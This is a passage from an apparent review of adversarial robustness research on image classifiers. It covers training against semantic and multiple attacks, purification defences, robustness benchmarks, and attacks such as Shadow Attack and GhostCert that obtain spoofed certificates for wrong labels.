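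Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Change | Label changed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Few pixels, automatic | 55 |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.3, automatic | 21 |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.3, by hand | 26 |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.4, automatic | 37 |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.4, by hand | 88 |

A certified MNIST network had a proved accuracy of 87% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof suggests it should, but agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. On the handmade digits it agreed with them on 12%, about the rate of random guessing. The proof is valid, but the region it covers includes changes that alter the correct label.

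Defended networks recognised the new label less often than undefended ones. Among the digits that people relabelled at the 0.3 limit, an undefended network gave the new label for 33%, and a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method at the same limit gave it for none. Training against larger changes made the problem worse, and it was already noticeable for limits below 0.1. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, because a network that is stable under those cannot easily ignore the strokes that distinguish digits. But networks trained this way against large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended one.

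Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because in 2020 it was the only image task on which networks withstood large changes. They expected the same trade-off on photographs once defences improved. In one of their examples, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is invisible. The face study of 2026 suggests that semantic limits carry the same risk. A network that accepted every BoundStyle edit up to β = 3 would match many pairs that most people see as two different people. StyleAT trains on edits of that size, though it searches for them in fewer steps.

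## Training classifiers against semantic attacks

Mądry and colleagues' min-max training works with any set of changes, as long as the trainer can search the set for a harmful one. Worst-of-10 training applied it to rotations. But an attacker may rotate a picture, recolour it or add noise, and robustness to one of these attacks carries over unevenly to the others. Networks trained on small pixel changes resist mild recolouring fairly well but do badly on rotated images. A defender can train on several attacks at once, or look for one larger set of changes that contains them all.

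### Training on noise and rotation together

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tried the first approach. For two sets of changes, S1 and S2, they measured a network's error in two ways:

average error = ½ · (error under S1 + error under S2)
worst-case error = share of images for which S1 or S2 contains a successful attack.

Each measure has a corresponding training strategy. The "average" strategy attacks every training image with both kinds of change and trains on both results. The "max" strategy also makes both attacked copies but trains only on the one with the higher loss. The computation for either strategy grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

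In one experiment, Tramèr and Boneh attacked each defended network directly, using either ℓ∞ noise (up to 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10) or rotations of up to 30° with shifts of up to 3 pixels. They searched the rotations and shifts exhaustively. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images. "Worst" means that the attacker picks the more harmful attack for each image.

| Trained on | MNIST, worst | MNIST, average | CIFAR-10, worst | CIFAR-10, average |
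|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.2 | 45.8 | 8.7 | 40.0 |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0 | 47.3 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| Both, "average" | 82.9 | 87.3 | 65.2 | 73.0 |
| Both, "max" | 83.8 | 87.6 | 65.7 | 72.4 |
| Ceiling | 91.4 | 93.0 | 71.0 | 76.8 |

The ceiling is the performance of a single network that matches each specialist on that specialist's own attack. Joint training fell short of it by 7.6 points on MNIST and 5.3 on CIFAR-10 in the worst case. These gaps are modest, given that each specialist is nearly useless against the other attack.

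The jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so the shortfall appears only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised images because they failed to learn features that survive both attacks. They also point out that rotating a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black corners. The networks did not learn to use this clue, but a program could reach the ceiling for average accuracy by sending pictures with black corners to the rotation specialist and all others to the noise specialist.

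Such a rule would fail against an attacker who mixes the two changes. Tramèr and Boneh call a mixture affine if it uses a share β of the rotation limit and a share 1 − β of the noise limit. At β = 0.5 on MNIST, the attacker may rotate by up to 15°, shift by up to 1.5 pixels and add noise of up to 0.15. These mixtures cut the accuracy of the "max" network from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing two kinds of norm-bounded noise, ℓ∞ and ℓ1, lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. For linear classifiers, Tramèr and Boneh proved that an attacker gains nothing by mixing two kinds of ℓp noise but can gain by mixing noise with rotation.

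Training on several attacks can also cause gradient masking, which makes a network look safer than it is. One MNIST network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise together resisted gradient-based attacks, but kept only 52% accuracy when the tests also included attacks that need no gradients. Its first layer had learned to output zero for any pixel below the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so small changes to them had no effect on the loss, and an attacker could not use the gradient to decide how to change them. Larger changes to a few pixels, which the ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits allow, still fooled the network.

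### Why noise and rotation can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that on one simple data distribution, no classifier can do well against both noise and rotation. Every example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and the classifier sees one strong feature and d weak ones:

x0 is drawn from N(y, 1/α²)
x1, …, xd are each drawn from N(yη, 1), with η = α/√d.

With α = 2, the sign of x0 gives the correct label 97.7% of the time. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all of them is as reliable as x0. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.02.

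An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 2η, here 0.04, can shift every weak feature so that their sum indicates the wrong label. The same shift hardly affects x0, so a classifier that relies on x0 is safe from this attack. If the features form a grid, like pixels, rotating or shifting the grid moves x0 to one of N positions but makes no difference to the weak features, because they are interchangeable. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, N is 49. A classifier that reads x0 from its usual position then gets a weak feature instead. It can't recognise x0 elsewhere, because a value near 1 does not stand out among features that vary by about 1.

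A classifier can avoid this by ignoring all N positions and adding up the other weak features, but then noise causes it to fail. By the theorem, the average of the two error rates is at least ½ − O(1/√N) for every classifier. As N grows, this bound approaches ½, the error rate of a classifier that always gives the same answer. Photographs are far more complex than this distribution, and the jointly trained networks did much better than guessing, so the theorem explains how a conflict can arise but not how severe it is in practice.

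Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *You can't have it all*, report a similar trade-off for random rotations, which no attacker chooses. Their theorem is less convincing. In their distribution, x0 equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and a rotation moves only the weak features. If a classifier's accuracy is at least 1 − η under every ℓ∞ attack up to a certain size (η is now an error rate), its accuracy after a random rotation is at most

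1 − (m/d) · (1 − ηp/(1 − p)),

where m/d stands for the size of the rotation steps, with ½ for half turns. They conclude that as p approaches ½ and η approaches 0, accuracy under half turns falls to 50%, no better than guessing.

But p and η cannot approach those values together. "Every attack" includes leaving the image alone, so the classifier's accuracy on unmodified images must be at least 1 − η. A step in the proof shows that this accuracy is also at most ηp/(1 − p), and both bounds can hold only if η is at least 1 − p. When p is near ½, then, no classifier is much more than 50% accurate under attack. When p is large there is no conflict, because a classifier that always returns x0 is right with probability p under both noise and rotation.

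Their evidence for the trade-off therefore comes from experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They used ordinary convolutional networks and group-equivariant ones, which have rotation built into their design. Training on progressively larger random rotations made predictions more stable under rotation but lowered accuracy under PGD. Adversarial training with progressively larger ℓ∞ limits did the reverse. They trained each network for only one of the two goals, so these results are weaker evidence than Tramèr and Boneh's about what joint training can achieve.

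### Training within a perceptual distance

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi look for a single set that contains many attacks. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), replaces the norm in the min-max formula with LPIPS distance:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x̃, y) over all x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε ].

Either a separate network (AlexNet) or the classifier being trained can compute the distance d. If the classifier computes it, the measure changes as training proceeds.

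PGD relies on moving an image back to the nearest point in the ball, which is easy for a norm ball but hard for a region that a neural network defines. The stronger of their two attacks, LPA, uses a penalty instead:

maximise over x̃: L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε).

The penalty is zero within the limit and grows with any excess. When used to test a network, the attack adjusts λ and then moves the final image back within the limit. Training uses a faster version that skips both steps, so some training images may exceed the limit.

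The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The attacks were run directly on each trained network. "Any of four" means an image counts as correct only if the network withstands all of the ℓ∞, ℓ2, warp (stAdv) and colour (ReColorAdv) attacks.

| Trained on | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warp | Colour | Any of four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
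| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Warp | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Colour | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All four, "average" | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| All four, "max" | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, own network | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

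PAT used none of the four attacks in training, yet its networks did at least as well against all four together as networks trained on all of them, and took a quarter of the time to train. When PAT used AlexNet to measure perceptual distance, its networks also beat those trained only on warps or only on colour changes at resisting that same attack. However, PAT lowers accuracy on unaltered images, down to 71.6%, and protects less against ℓ∞ noise than ℓ∞ training does. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, PAT kept up to 32.5% accuracy against five unseen attacks together, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training.

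The likely reason is that LPIPS assigns similar distances to noise, warps and recolouring that people notice about equally, whereas ℓp distances for these changes vary widely. A moderate LPIPS limit therefore includes many changes of all three kinds. In a study with about 14,000 judgements, participants saw two images for one second each and said whether they were the same. Across attack settings, the share who noticed a difference had a correlation of 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance. Fazlija and colleagues found much weaker correlations, but they compared results for individual images and used large edits, while this study averaged over many images and used small edits.

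The best classifier trained with perceptual adversarial training (PAT) kept only 9.8% accuracy under the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), which PAT was built to resist. *R-LPIPS* (2023) uses adversarial training to harden LPIPS, the measure of visual difference used in PAT, and reports that PAT is highly vulnerable to attacks limited by the hardened measure. This is partly because the two measures have different scales, so the same numerical limit may allow more visible changes under one than under the other.

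### Sequences of ordinary edits

PAT does much worse when the changes are larger. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) attacked it with a sequence of edits to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, optionally with added ℓ∞ noise. The order of the edits affects the result. If a pixel has the value 0.4, adding 0.2 and then multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.9, but multiplying first gives 0.8.

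Their attack uses gradient steps to adjust the strength of each edit within a fixed range. To choose the order, it keeps a table of weights for placing each edit at each point in the sequence. It builds a blended image from these weights, raises the weights that increase the loss, rescales every row and column to sum to 1, and picks the best complete order. Compared with using a random order, searching for the order raised the attack's success rate by about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7 points on ImageNet.

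Generalised adversarial training (GAT) uses these sequences as the attack in the min-max formula. Training from scratch was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started from a network already trained against ℓ∞ noise. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with the order of each sequence set by the attack.

| Training | No attack | Five edits | Five edits and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
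| ℓ∞ | 87.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| PAT, own network | 82.4 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
| GAT | 82.1 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

Both PAT networks did worse against the five edits than the network with no defence. PAT's robustness to unseen attacks therefore covers small warps and recolourings but not large shifts in hue or brightness, which move an image much further in LPIPS distance. ℓ∞ training also lowered accuracy under the five edits. On ImageNet, accuracy under them was 38.9% for GAT, 20.6% for the ordinary network and 9.0% for an ℓ∞-trained one. GAT's accuracy fell to 11.8% when noise was added.

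The attack targeted each defended network directly, but GAT's figures are probably still too high because the attack adjusted each edit for only ten gradient steps, and gradient search works poorly for rotations. These comparisons also test GAT only on combinations of the six changes it trained on, so they do not show how it would perform against a new kind of attack, such as a smooth warp.

### Benchmarks with many attacks

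A defender who knows the test attacks can train on them, so a fair test of robustness to new attacks has to use attacks withheld from training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun et al., 2019) introduces the benchmark ImageNet-UA for this purpose. It has six attacks meant only for testing: ℓ1 noise, warping, changes to the frequency values that JPEG files store, fog, snow and a striped texture. The attacker uses gradients to optimise each attack's settings, such as the direction of the snowflakes.

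A defence's score against attack A is

A classifier's UAR against an attack A is 100 times the sum of its accuracies at six strengths of A, divided by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training on A achieved at those strengths.

A score of 50 means the defence has half the accuracy that training on that attack would give. Testing at several strengths matters because a network trained on ℓ2 noise seemed to resist weak warps but failed against stronger ones. The next table shows how the ℓ∞ limit used in training, in units of 1/255, affected scores on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

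| ℓ∞ limit in training | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Score, ℓ∞ attack | Mean score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on ℓ∞ noise also helps against unseen attacks when the noise limit is at most 4. Beyond 8, the network gets better at resisting the noise but worse at everything else, a decline that an ℓ∞ test alone would not show. Training on ℓ2 noise carried over better to unseen attacks, with a mean score of up to 50.7. Joint training on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise reached 50.9 but took twice the computation.

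Some training methods that don't use attacks also helped a little. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, raised the mean score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images. Pre-training a larger network on about a billion images raised its score by only 5.6 points. A later version of the paper expands the collection to nineteen attacks.

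In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended networks against nine kinds of attack, including warps, recolouring and changes within an LPIPS limit. They used 20 strengths of each attack, making 2,880 tests in total. Like Kang and colleagues, they divided each accuracy by the best that specialised training achieves. Average performance across attacks had improved, but in the worst case every defence did worse than random guessing. The worst case is a demanding measure, because weakness to one attack at one strength is enough to produce a low score, but it is the relevant measure if the attacker can choose the attack. Dai and colleagues left out hue shifts and rotations of the kind Hsiung and colleagues use, which they consider weaker than attacks that optimise over pixels, such as stAdv and ReColorAdv.

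### Training on edited faces

Shapira and colleagues (2026) extended adversarial training to edits made with a generative model. Their defence, StyleAT, fine-tunes a face-recognition network on pictures from their BoundStyle attack. It minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

λ1 · L_clean + λ2 · L_edit + λ3 · L_pixel, with λ1 + λ2 + λ3 = 1.

The first is for unaltered photographs and the second for BoundStyle edits. For the third, the trainer adds ℓ∞ noise of up to 24/255 to pictures that BoundStyle has already edited, because some semantic attacks, DiffPrivate among them, also hide fine noise in the picture. All three losses have the same form:

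max(0, sim(n, a) − sim(p, a) + μ).

Here a is the photograph that the attack may alter, p is another photograph of the same person, and n is the photograph in the batch with the highest computed similarity to a among those of other people. The loss is zero when a's similarity to p exceeds its similarity to n by at least the margin μ. If μ were 0.2, similarities of 0.7 to p and 0.6 to n would give a loss of 0.1.

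The training data were 52,269 pairs of photographs from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity pictures. Running the full attack on all of them would have taken too long, so training used only 3 of the attack's usual 30 steps, at the largest limit, β = 3. For the ResNet, the weights were 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2. Converting the photographs into latent codes and tuning the generator took about nine GPU-days, and training then took four days on eight GPUs.

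The next table gives the ResNet's accuracy on true matches, in per cent, when the attacker uses the defended network's gradients. The training did not use DiffPrivate.

| Attack and limit | LFW, undefended | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, undefended | VGG-Face, StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 1 | 93.5 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 88.5 |
| BoundStyle, 1.5 | 83.8 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 81.4 |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 70.8 | 84.3 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
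| BoundStyle, 3 | 39.5 | 50.7 | 34.6 | 35.3 |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 71.8 | 86.6 | 30.3 | 41.9 |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8 | 47.2 | 17.4 | 18.1 |

StyleAT helped in every case and did not reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs. The largest gain under these adapted attacks was 20.9 points, for a second network, RepVGG, against DiffPrivate. At the highest limits on VGG-Face, however, the gain was 0.7 points, or one pair out of 156. An older defence, which trains on faces with adversarial patches to counter eyeglasses designed to fool face recognition, came close to StyleAT against DiffPrivate, but against BoundStyle it often did worse than no defence at all.

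The gains look much larger when the attacker ignores the defence. On LFW, StyleAT was 88.9% accurate on DiffPrivate pictures made for the undefended RepVGG at the highest limit, 50.9 points more than the undefended network. When the attack used StyleAT's own gradients, its accuracy was 50.0%, a gain of only 12 points.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often the networks missed a true match under attack. They did not test photographs of one person edited to pass as another, and a network that tolerates larger changes to a face might be easier to deceive with such photographs. They also considered using a deepfake detector to reject edited pictures, but it would also flag harmless beauty filters and would not identify the person in the picture.

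### Cleaning the picture first

Purification tries to remove the attack from the image without changing the classifier. DiffPure adds noise to the input and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope that the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise. Shapira and colleagues tested it on attacks made for the undefended face-recognition networks. It raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 points against BoundStyle.

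They suggest that DiffPure works when the attack comes from a diffusion model. A simpler explanation is that DiffPure removes the fine noise in DiffPrivate's pictures, as ordinary filters also do. An older-looking face or a different pose is still a plausible picture, so a diffusion model would not be expected to undo the change. These attacks were not adapted to DiffPure, so even the favourable result is an upper limit on its robustness. Xiao and colleagues tested a blurring defence against warps, and an adapted attack defeated it.

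Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, replace the input image with several generated views of the same vehicle. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms an image of the ground from echoes recorded by a moving platform. For each view, their program picks a random viewing direction, uses a diffusion-based generator to produce a radar image of the vehicle from that direction, and classifies the result. After up to ten views, it returns the most frequent label. This resembles the vote over rotated copies that Engstrom and colleagues used, and neither method provides a certificate.

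They tested it on 500 radar images of ten kinds of ground vehicle. Two of the attacks, PGD and its single-step version FGSM, add pixel noise. The other two, OTSA and SMGAA, imitate extra radar-reflecting points in the scene. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the noise attacks at their strongest setting. The third column is for a vote over copies of each image with slight Gaussian noise added (σ = 0.002).

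| Attack | No defence | Noisy copies | One new view | Ten new views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00 | 99.45 | 85.09 | 94.72 |
| FGSM | 0.20 | 0.54 | 83.45 | 94.36 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 82.36 | 94.18 |
| OTSA, three reflectors | 30.51 | 27.64 | 75.27 | 85.63 |
| SMGAA, one reflector | 53.94 | 60.27 | 81.45 | 91.63 |

A single generated view restores most of the accuracy, so the protection comes mainly from redrawing the vehicle. The vote adds about 10 points. The comparison with noisy copies is less informative because accuracy without any attack dropped to 20% at σ = 0.02. This suggests that the classifier had not been trained to handle noise, which randomized smoothing normally requires.

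None of the four attacks changes the viewpoint, and in their standard form they target the classifier alone. An adapted attacker would calculate gradients through the generator as well and look for a change that survives in most of the new views. Until someone tests such an attack, the 94% result under PGD shows only that redrawing the vehicle removes noise designed for a classifier without the generator.

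## Attacks that obtain a certificate for the wrong label

Adversarial training and purification do not guarantee that an untried attack will fail. A certified defence proves that no change within a certified radius will alter the classifier's label. But the proof applies to the picture the classifier receives, which an attacker may already have changed. If the classifier mislabels that picture, the proof shows that it gives the same wrong label to every picture within the radius. A valid certificate for the wrong label on an attacked input is called a spoofed certificate.

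### How far the picture has to move

If a smoothed classifier labels an unaltered image correctly with a certified radius R, an attacker has to alter the image by an ℓ2 norm of at least R to change the label. Just past the boundary between the two classes, noisy copies of the image split almost evenly between them, so the classifier abstains or returns a tiny radius. The attacker therefore moves the image further into the wrong class, until nearly all the noisy copies receive the wrong label. The formula for the radius uses only the share of copies given each label, so it gives the attacked image a large radius, as it would a clear picture of that class.

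The two certificates together set a minimum distance. If the attacked image x′ has a different label and a certified radius R′, the balls around x and x′ cannot overlap, because any image in both would need two labels. So

‖x′ − x‖ ≥ R + R′.

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Ghiasi and colleagues measured average radii of 0.47 for unaltered images and 0.65 for attacked ones. An attack between two images with these radii needs an ℓ2 change of at least 1.12, the sum of the radii. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, that is about 5/255 each, less than the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Real attacks need more than this minimum, but the minimum distance does not imply that the change must be visible.

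The same argument applies to interval bounds. If a network certifies both images against ℓ∞ changes of up to ε, at least one pixel value must differ between them by 2ε or more.

A spoofed certificate is true, whereas a faulty program can issue a false one. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a mistake in an earlier certifier, which certified any image on which all the network's scores were equal. An attacker with the network's weights could search for an image that made every score zero, and the program would certify it at any radius. Correcting the program stops that attack, but spoofing works even on a program without mistakes.

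### The Shadow Attack, term by term

Ghiasi and colleagues' Shadow Attack, published in 2020, looks for a change δ and a wrong label w that solve

minimise: average over noise η of L(x + δ + η, w) + λc · C(δ) + λtv · TV(δ) + λs · D(δ).

The first term is the spoofing loss, where L is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network assigns a high probability to w. The attacker needs the wrong label on as many noisy copies of the image as possible, whereas an ordinary attack needs it on only one image. At σ = 0.5, an attack that produces the wrong label on 60% of the copies changes the prediction but gives a certified radius of only 0.13, while one that produces it on 90% gives 0.64. The attack therefore averages the loss over 400 noisy copies. It repeats the search for each possible wrong label and keeps the best result.

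The other three terms keep the change inconspicuous:

- TV is the total variation, which grows when neighbouring pixels change by different amounts. A change that brightens one pixel and darkens the next is expensive, while a gradual one is cheap. The stAdv attack has a similar penalty for its warps.
- C limits the overall size of the change. It is necessary because adding the same amount everywhere has no total variation at all, so the attacker could otherwise shift the whole picture's colour for free. Ghiasi and colleagues describe C as a limit on the change in each channel's mean, but their formula averages absolute values, which is stricter. Brightening half the picture by 0.1 and darkening the other half by 0.1 leaves the means alone but costs as much as brightening all of it.
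- D measures how differently the red, green and blue channels change. If all three change equally, the pixel becomes lighter or darker without a shift towards any one colour, and D is zero.

One version of the attack drops D and applies one array of changes to all three channels, so the change is always grey. Among images on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, this version found a wrong label for 98.5%, and the version with three separate channels found one for all of them. The main experiments used 300 gradient steps, but ten were enough in a test on ten CIFAR-10 images.

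The Shadow Attack is additive. Like PGD, it chooses a separate change for every pixel, without a common function or flow field tying the pixels together. Ghiasi and colleagues nevertheless call its results semantic adversarial examples, because the attack has no fixed ℓp limit and its penalties favour changes that resemble natural ones. A smooth grey change looks like a soft shadow or a patch of light. In one of their examples, the smoothed ImageNet classifier labels an image "hook" even though it still looks like a black swan.

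The name fits if people would still give the picture its old label, but Ghiasi and colleagues offer only printed examples as evidence and did not test this with participants. The penalties discourage conspicuous changes but don't rule them out, so the attack may still produce one if it lowers the spoofing loss enough.

### Spoofed radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table compares the average certified radius of unaltered images, under whatever label the classifier gave them, with that of Shadow Attack images. Standard deviations are in brackets.

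| σ | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 (0.056) | 0.22 (0.005) | not reported | not reported |
| 0.25 | 0.30 (0.111) | 0.35 (0.062) | 0.30 (0.109) | 0.31 (0.109) |
| 0.50 | 0.47 (0.234) | 0.65 (0.14) | 0.61 (0.217) | 0.38 (0.191) |
| 1.00 | 0.78 (0.556) | 0.85 (0.442) | 1.04 (0.519) | 0.64 (0.322) |

On CIFAR-10, attacked images received larger certified radii than unaltered ones at every noise level. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.65 means that the classifier gave about 90% of the noisy copies the same wrong label, while a radius of 0.47 corresponds to about 83% agreement.

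In Ghiasi and colleagues' ImageNet results, the average radii for spoofed and natural images are practically equal at σ = 0.25, and the spoofed radii are nearly 40% smaller at 0.5 and 1.0. These figures do not support their summary that attacked images get larger radii on average across models and noise levels. Part of the shortfall may arise because they tried only ten fixed labels, as trying all 999 wrong labels for each image would have taken too long. The easiest wrong class for a given picture was usually not among the ten. Even so, a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5 means that more than three-quarters of the noisy copies agreed on the wrong label.

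Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier that had been adversarially trained, with training images that included attacks on the smoothed classifier itself. At σ = 0.5, its average certified radius was 0.60 for unaltered images and 0.65 for attacked ones. Compared with ordinary smoothing, adversarial training raised the average for unaltered images from 0.47 but did not change the average for attacked ones. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes the classifier too insensitive to change in general, which would enlarge the certified radii for right and wrong labels alike. They used only 40% of the images from the main test, so the difference of 0.05 is imprecise.

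### Spoofing interval bounds

The Shadow Attack needs a different spoofing loss against CROWN-IBP, which uses no noise. CROWN-IBP's training loss includes a term for the computed bounds, and the attack uses the same term to tighten the bounds around the wrong label.

Ghiasi and colleagues define the attack error as the percentage of attacked images that the network either labels correctly or labels wrongly without a certificate. Subtracting it from 100% gives the percentage with both a wrong label and a certificate. The next table compares this with the percentage of unaltered CIFAR-10 images that received the correct label and a certificate. Both are averages over several networks.

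| ℓ∞ limit | Networks | Unaltered, correct and certified | Attacked, wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42.5 | 46.1 |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46.1 | 50.2 |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 27.9 | 33.1 |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 28.8 | 32.7 |

In all four groups, the attack obtained certificates for wrong labels more often than the unaltered images obtained them for correct ones. For the 2/255 limit, the paper's text states that roughly 15% of attacked images were certified, but the attack errors in its table, 53.89% and 49.77%, imply about half. The table is the better guide because it gives the minimum, mean and maximum for each group of networks rather than one rounded figure.

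When Ghiasi and colleagues used the ordinary classification loss, which rewards only a wrong label, the attack errors were about 50% larger. At 8/255 that would leave almost no spoofed certificates. Producing a wrong label is therefore much easier than producing one with a certificate, and an evaluation that uses only standard attacks would miss most spoofed certificates. The success rates may include some easy cases, because the definition of success does not exclude images that the network had mislabelled before the attack.

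### GhostCert: smaller changes in chosen regions

The Shadow Attack left open whether spoofing on ImageNet requires large changes. Vo and colleagues (2026) tested this with GhostCert, which has a fixed ℓ2 budget and alters only the parts of the image that most affect the classifier's output.

The attack first builds a mask. For a convolutional network, GradCAM uses gradients to produce a saliency map, which marks how much each area contributed to the answer. Such maps are blurry and ignore the outlines of objects, so GhostCert combines them with regions from the Segment Anything Model, a network that divides a picture along its natural boundaries. Each region M, with M = 1 inside and 0 outside, gets the score

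score(M) = Σ M·S / (Σ M + Σ S),

where S is the saliency map and the sums run over all pixels. The numerator rewards a region for covering salient pixels, and the denominator penalises it for being large. The five regions with the highest scores form the mask. For a transformer, the network's attention map takes the place of GradCAM.

GhostCert then adds Gaussian noise to copies of the image and adjusts the change to raise the loss on them, much as the Shadow Attack does. After each step, it rescales the change to fit the budget and removes any part of the change outside the mask. It has no penalties for colour or smoothness.

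This makes GhostCert a norm-bounded attack on selected pixels rather than a strictly semantic attack. Its ℓ2 budgets, from 2 to 10, are simply larger than the certified radii. On a 224 × 224 picture, a norm of 10 spread evenly over all the values changes each by about 7/255, though the mask concentrates the change on the selected pixels. Brightening the same picture by 0.1, which would not lead anyone to relabel it, is a change of norm 38.8. GhostCert matters for semantic attacks because it shows how small the gap is between the edge of a certificate's ball and a change that people would notice.

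In one of Vo and colleagues' examples, the unaltered image had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack obtained a radius of 1.14 for a wrong label with a change of norm 13.28, and GhostCert obtained 1.23 with a change of norm 4.

The radius of 1.23 was the largest the test could return. Vo and colleagues certified each image with 1,000 noisy copies, compared with 100,000 in Cohen and colleagues' original experiments. With 1,000 copies, the test can certify a radius of at most about 2.46σ, or 1.23 at σ = 0.5, and only if every copy receives the same label. All 1,000 copies of the attacked image must therefore have received the wrong label. More copies could have certified a larger radius for both natural and attacked images.

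### Three smoothed defences under attack

Vo and colleagues attacked three defences based on randomized smoothing: a single ResNet-50, an ensemble of three ResNet-50s trained to predict consistently under noise, and DensePure, which uses a diffusion model. For each defence and noise level, they chose 100 ImageNet images that the defence classified correctly and certified.

GhostCert succeeded more often than the Shadow Attack on the single network at all three noise levels (σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0). On the ensemble, the Shadow Attack's success rate levelled off at about 40%, while GhostCert's reached nearly 100% at σ = 0.25. Against DensePure at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on 30% to 100% of the images, depending on the budget, and the Shadow Attack on 30% to 65%.

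These rates overstate how often the attacks produced a spoofed certificate. In the appendix, Vo and colleagues define an untargeted attack as successful whenever the defence does not certify the original label, so an abstention would count even though it gives the attacker no certificate.

Their targeted tests avoid this problem because the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and only a certificate for that label counts. On the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded for over 80% of the images and the Shadow Attack for just over 20%. Both attacks succeeded less often at higher noise levels. In a smaller test on 20 images with the ensemble at σ = 0.5, GhostCert never obtained the chosen label with a budget of 2 and obtained it for 30% of the images with a budget of 10.

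The minimum distance explains part of this. At σ = 1.0, the average certified radius on ImageNet in Ghiasi and colleagues' table is 1.04. With a budget of 2, an attack on an image with that radius cannot obtain a spoofed certificate larger than 0.96. On the ensemble, the spoofed radii stayed below the original ones for every attack at σ = 1.0, but came close to or exceeded them at σ = 0.5. Stronger noise thus gives some protection, but it also makes the classifier less accurate. Cohen and colleagues reported that raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered a smoothed ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images from 67% to 44%.

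The table checks the idea behind GhostCert on the same 20 images. It gives success rates in per cent for different ways of choosing which pixels to change, with the ensemble at σ = 0.5.

| Pixels the attack may change | Any wrong label, budget 2 | Any wrong label, budget 10 | Chosen label, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most salient regions | 35 | 90 | 30 |
| Five random regions | 10 | 45 | 0 |
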